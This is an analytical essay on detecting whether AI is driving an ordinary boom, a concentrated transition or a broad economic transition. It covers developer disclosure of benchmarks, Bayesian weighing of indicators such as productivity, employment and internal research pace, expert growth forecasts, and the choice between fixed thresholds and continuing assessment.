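A growing delay between building and releasing models makes progress look slower than it is, while a constant delay only means the public learns of it later. Suppose internal progress is running at twice its old pace, but over one year the delay grows from two months to six. The public then sees eight months of internal progress in that year, equal to 16 months at the old pace, and concludes that progress has sped up by a third. If companies stopped releasing their best models altogether, the scores of public models could flatten just as internal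 research sped up sharply.

In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton describe Cotra's proposal that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they release anything. This would remove a company's control over the timing. It would work only with tests on which the best models can't yet get the maximum score. Companies should also have to state how much computing they allowed per attempt, since a model often scores higher with more computing.

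OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how badly the company's internal base models predict text. It falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for models with transformative abilities in mathematics and security. A benchmark stops measuring progress once models can answer all its questions, but this measure doesn't have that limit. However, figures from different companies aren't comparable, and nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given value.

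Cotra also wants companies to report the share of code changes that were mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This is more informative than the share AI wrote, because human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a sharp rise in the share AI reviews would suggest that the bottleneck was disappearing. Companies might object that such figures would help competitors. A third party could publish an industry average, but with so few companies, people could guess which one had caused a change in the average. A government agency could collect the data confidentially, although Cotra doubts that a small agency could interpret it quickly enough or raise a credible alarm without open scientific debate.

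The benchmark scores are the better place to start. The usual argument for secrecy is weakest for them, because they show how capable a model is without revealing how the company built it.

### Would faster AI research produce general ability?

Faster AI research brings a transition only if it produces systems that can do work other than AI research. One objection to expecting this is that most skills require practice in the world. A plant manager learns which supplier exaggerates and which machine fails in wet weather, and most of this knowledge isn't written down. A better learning algorithm still needs something to learn from, and a laboratory can't produce years of experience in thousands of occupations by running more experiments on its own chips. Huxiu reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, lists specialist know-how, working processes and experiments as AI's remaining gaps, even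 though he argues that superintelligence is arriving.

Anthropic accepts part of this. It writes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" and that such bottlenecks will still set the pace of change for most people.

A common reply is that AI systems can pool their experience. If 10,000 copies of a system each do a task for one day and learn from the results, together they gain 27 years of practice. This works well when results arrive quickly, as in customer service or programming, but helps much less when a decision takes five years to succeed or fail, because extra copies don't shorten the wait. Companies would also have to allow this sharing, and a manufacturer may not want its suppliers' secrets in a model its rivals use.

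Another reply is that research could reduce the amount of practice a system needs. People learn to drive in tens of hours because they already understand roads, objects and other people. If automated research produced systems that learned as efficiently, they would need far less experience of each new job. Reasoning models are some evidence for this, since they learned mostly from mathematics and code but proved useful elsewhere. However, when models designed evaluations for METR, the results were poor, which is evidence that much still fails to transfer.

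Forecasters who take both considerations seriously still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, attributes much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk to differences in how quickly people expect capable AI to change the physical world. Cotra suggests measuring this by asking how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work.

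The objection gives good reason to expect a delay of years in nursing, management and much of manufacturing. It has little force in software security, because an AI system can practise attacks on copies of the target software. A developer with much faster research could therefore gain a dangerous advantage in software security while its models were still poor at management.

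## Combining the signs into one judgement

In late 2026, US productivity growth looks ordinary, while METR judges that one developer's models are improving about twice as fast as before. An analyst can combine these signs by asking how likely each would be under an ordinary boom, a concentrated transition and a broad transition. Even a striking sign doesn't help distinguish two hypotheses if it is equally likely under both.

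### A worked example

Using Bayes' rule, the analyst gives each hypothesis a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of seeing the sign if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose national productivity growth stays close to its usual rate for several years, and an outside audit then finds that AI has doubled the pace of research at one developer.

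| | Ordinary boom | Concentrated transition | Broad transition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood of flat productivity growth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Starting probability × likelihood | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the productivity figures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Likelihood of the audit's finding | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the audit | 30% | 67% | 3% |

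Flat productivity nearly rules out a broad transition, but it hardly helps to distinguish a concentrated transition from a boom because it is about equally likely under both. The audit's finding is five times as likely under a concentrated transition as under a boom, which is enough to make the concentrated transition the more probable of the two, where before the boom was.

Under each hypothesis, the likelihoods of all possible results must add up to 1. A fast rise in productivity would therefore have had likelihoods of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 under the three hypotheses, and would have changed their starting probabilities to 29%, 29% and 43%. Writing down the likelihoods of both results in advance stops an analyst from counting both a rise and its absence as evidence for the same hypothesis.

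### How much the inputs matter

| Change to the example | Ordinary boom | Concentrated transition | Broad transition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 67% | 3% |
| Flat productivity has a likelihood of 0.9 in a concentrated transition | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| The analyst starts at 85%, 10% and 5% | 64% | 33% | 3% |
| The audit's finding has a likelihood of 0.25 in a boom | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| The auditors sometimes make mistakes | 48% | 50% | 2% |

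The judgement depends most on the starting probabilities and on the probability that an audit would report a doubling during an ordinary boom. If the latter is above about 0.22, an ordinary boom remains the most likely explanation.

The likelihood has to describe what the auditors report, which may not be true. In the last row, they report a doubling 90% of the time when it is real and 15% of the time when it isn't. The chance of such a report during a boom is then:

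(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.15) = 0.225

The same calculation gives 0.525 for a concentrated transition. A small risk of error therefore turns a clear lead into a near tie. METR's actual assessment covers a narrow range of tasks and has heavy redactions, so it is weaker evidence than the audit in the example.

### The main indicators

| Indicator | Ordinary boom | Concentrated transition | Broad transition | Publication delay | Ease of manipulation |
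| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National productivity growth | Near normal | Near normal | Several points above normal | Five weeks, then years of revisions | Hard |
| Productivity by industry | Exposed industries keep roughly their usual lead | One or two industries break with their past | Gains reach less exposed industries | Over a year for full accounts | Hard |
| Employment in exposed occupations | Small gap, mostly among the young | Similar, or larger in a few occupations | Large gap at all ages | About two months for payroll data | Hard, but employers can misstate the reasons for layoffs |
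| AI spending relative to payroll | Low at most firms | High at a few firms, with rising output | High at the typical firm, with rising output | No regular figures | Moderate |
| Investment in AI computing | High | High | High, with revenue to match | About a month | Moderate, since leasing hides some of it |
| Long-term real interest rates | Near normal | Near normal | Several points above normal | None | Hard |
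| Public benchmark scores | Rising | Rising, or flat if developers withhold their best models | Rising | Days, for released models | Easy |
| Results in specialist fields | Faster where computers can check answers | Also faster where experts need months to judge | Faster in most fields, with new products | Days to months | Easy for counts, hard for checked proofs |
| Research pace inside developers | Modestly faster | At least twice as fast, with gains in other work | At least twice as fast, with gains in other work | No schedule | Moderate, since the developer controls access |

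The official statistics are hard to manipulate and come out on schedule, but few of them distinguish a boom from a concentrated transition. The pace of research inside AI developers does distinguish the two, but nobody publishes it regularly.

A reliable indicator can therefore be a poor one for telling the three hypotheses apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, rates trends in compute and capital investment as the most robust signals of AI progress. Both would be high under all three hypotheses, so even perfect data on them would barely change the probabilities.

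Manipulation weakens a sign as evidence because it makes the same reading more likely under every hypothesis. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the model Meta released. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions.

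Economic models can help estimate the likelihoods. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) describes scenarios by Korinek and colleagues in which US GDP in January 2030 is $33.56 trillion without AI and $34.10 trillion with modest AI progress. An unrelated recession could easily hide that difference, which is only 1.6% after four years. GDP is $36.34 trillion in the substantial scenario, 8% higher than without AI, and $44.44 trillion in the extreme scenario.

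Unemployment is even less informative. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* puts the rate within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles economic growth. It becomes a clear sign only in the extreme scenario, where nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. An analyst who treats normal unemployment as strong evidence against a transition is assuming, probably without realising it, that any transition would be extreme.

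### Common errors

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if each sign adds something new. Suppose staff at the audited developer also say that AI has made them much more productive. On its own, that might have a likelihood of 0.3 in a boom and 0.7 in a concentrated transition. But once auditors have found a doubling, the staff would probably say so either way, so the likelihoods might be 0.8 and 0.9, and the second sign would add almost nothing. An analyst who mistakenly counted the audit's finding twice would put the probability of a concentrated transition at 87% instead of 67%. Chip rents, memory prices and data-centre investment also overlap, since all three rise with demand for AI computing.

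Choosing indicators after seeing the data is misleading. If an analyst follows 20 unrelated indicators and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An analyst who then reports only that indicator will appear to have found a transition. Analysts can avoid this by listing the indicators in advance and reporting all of them, including those that show no change.

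A lack of reports is evidence only if somebody was in a position to notice. Suppose nobody has reported a doubling at another developer, but there was only a 10% chance that anyone would have audited it. With the likelihoods from the example, the probability of no report is 0.99 in a boom and 0.95 in a concentrated transition, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence either way. If auditors had certainly looked and found no doubling, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.5, which is real evidence for a boom.

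### What growth do experts expect?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
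| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups agree closely about the near future but differ more about the 2040s, especially if AI progress is rapid. In that case, the economists' own range is 1% to 7%. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth despite capable AI was slow and uneven adoption.

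About 84% of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 comes from each person's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the rest comes from disagreement over AI's economic effects, including its adoption, because the scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it.

Some of these forecasts may already be out of date. The economists gave a 39% probability to "slow" progress, in which AI in 2030 handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In METR's tests, a model released in February 2026 could already complete about half of 12-hour tasks. Real jobs are messier than test tasks, but the result is still a reason to give the slow scenario a lower probability than the economists did.

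In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect more growth than the economists in the survey do, and much less than many people in the AI industry do. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30% is possible. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think a more reasonable baseline is 4–5%, a rate that would roughly double GDP in 15 years.

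They accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, but it would need fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the things AI makes cheap, enough buyers and investment, no cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value, and automated research that makes technology advance explosively. They suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. That is plausible, but it casts doubt only on the insiders' judgement of the economy, not on their evidence about their own laboratories.

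Other recent surveys are vaguer about numbers:

- The Financial Times asked 94 economists in October, and 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years, as Huxiu reported. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment.
- NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) found that 151 American business economists were optimistic about AI and productivity but increasingly concerned about how companies finance data centres.
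- Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expect growth to continue, and that their most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. They thought a collapse in AI spending was its likeliest cause.

Macroeconomists who worry most about a collapse in spending seem to have an ordinary boom in mind. But an analyst should not count their forecasts as another sign, because forecasters rely largely on the same public statistics. The forecasts are more useful for setting likelihoods. If most economists are right that even rapid AI progress would raise growth by only about a percentage point, normal GDP growth is weak evidence of how capable AI has become.

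### The Federal Reserve note

The most practical published scheme is the July 2026 note by Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. They sort their indicators into three groups: capabilities and costs, investment and adoption, and productivity and labour. They chose these groups because the effects of general-purpose technologies have usually arrived in that order. They publish the data, so anyone can update most of the series.

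They name three signs of a shift towards broader change:

- a sustained change in the job market for groups exposed to AI
- a link between companies' capital spending and productivity gains
- a widening gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure.

As of July, they saw none of these clearly and judged that the evidence fitted a "buildout phase" better than the start of broad displacement. Carollo and colleagues similarly described AI's effects on the job market as small and somewhat mixed.

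This seems a fair reading of the public data, but one would expect a buildout phase in both a boom and a concentrated transition. The scheme includes METR's measure of the tasks that released models can do, but no measure of how much AI speeds up research inside the companies that build the models, so it is a scheme for detecting a broad transition.

It also has no numerical thresholds. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has now lagged for several years in payroll data, and the gap widened between 2025 and 2026. Two analysts could agree on these data but disagree about whether they show a "sustained change". The judgement also depends on which industries an analyst watches. Soto and colleagues track layoffs and job openings in the information sector, but they cite research showing that programming-intensive jobs are concentrated in professional and technical services. An analyst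 who watched only the information sector could miss many of the layoffs among programmers.

Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, report investment, AI adoption, robots, electricity use and jobs separately, because a single index could hide differences between them. They also keep observed data apart from projections, which is worth copying. But they conclude that the pressure for a transition is already measurable, even though most of their indicators would also rise in an ordinary boom.

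### Tripwires or continuing assessment

In their review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They would instead use indicators to structure a continuing assessment. A meaningful threshold is hard to choose in advance, experts argue about its importance once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that researchers designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones.

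The case for fixed thresholds is that continuing assessment makes it easy to explain away each new reading. An investor who owns AI shares, or a company that wants to release a model, can usually find a reason why the latest figure doesn't count. If they wrote down a threshold beforehand, it is at least visible that they have changed their minds.

Moll has accepted such a threshold in a public bet. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes the bet as being on whether US GDP per person, after inflation, will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, a probability of 20%. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. The threshold is clear, but it is far too high for early warning, because growth could reach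 10% a year, several times its normal rate, without settling the bet.

The two positions overlap, because Sarma and colleagues also recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans. They suggest AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The sensible compromise is for crossing a threshold to require a review by a named group within a set time, without deciding the response in advance. Each threshold should specify a data source and a number. "More than half of AI research" needs to be more precise about both, since a company could get very different answers by counting lines of code, hours of work or experiments.

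### False alarms and missed transitions

How much evidence is enough depends on what the analyst would do with it. If acting needlessly costs *F* and failing to act when necessary costs *M*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a transition is above:

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a transition would be 20 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, a precaution is worth taking once the probability of a transition exceeds about 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In the earlier example, the combined probability of a concentrated or broad transition was between 36% and 72%, depending on the inputs. A cheap precaution with a 5% threshold is therefore worthwhile whichever inputs are used, but whether an expensive measure with a 50% threshold is worthwhile depends on the inputs.

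Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against preparing early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will still have produced useful expertise and ways of testing AI. But premature regulation could favour large companies over small ones, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research. Nobody can measure how many inventions would be lost as a result. Almost any precaution looks worthwhile if one imagines a large enough catastrophe. False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

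They recommend matching the response to the kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before anybody sells it. Help for workers can wait until AI affects jobs and wages, although governments need years to build the systems that deliver it. A concentrated transition would therefore justify action on security well before it justified a large programme for displaced workers.

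### Who could collect the missing data

AI developers are best placed to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, but each has a reason to withhold its measurements if its rivals withhold theirs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that voluntary commitments or information-sharing arranged by governments could overcome this. They want developers to agree on a standard format now, even if they share nothing yet. A standard format is worth having because figures from different companies are otherwise very hard to compare.

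Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could test unreleased models if developers give them access. Independent groups such as METR and Epoch AI already do part of this work. Public or charitable funders could pay them to do it more often, because annual reports are too slow if large changes are possible within a few years.

Statistical agencies are the obvious source of data on what ordinary companies spend on AI, but prices are harder to measure. Soto and colleagues left the price of AI services out of their published data because large customers negotiate private contracts, and because a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task. An agency with the legal power to collect confidential business data could ask a sample of companies what they pay to complete a fixed set of tasks.

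Forecasting platforms could help check the likelihoods. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Organisers could also ask forecasters what they would expect under each hypothesis, for example how large the employment gap in exposed occupations would be in 2027 during an ordinary boom. If they did, they could learn within two years whose likelihoods deserved more weight.
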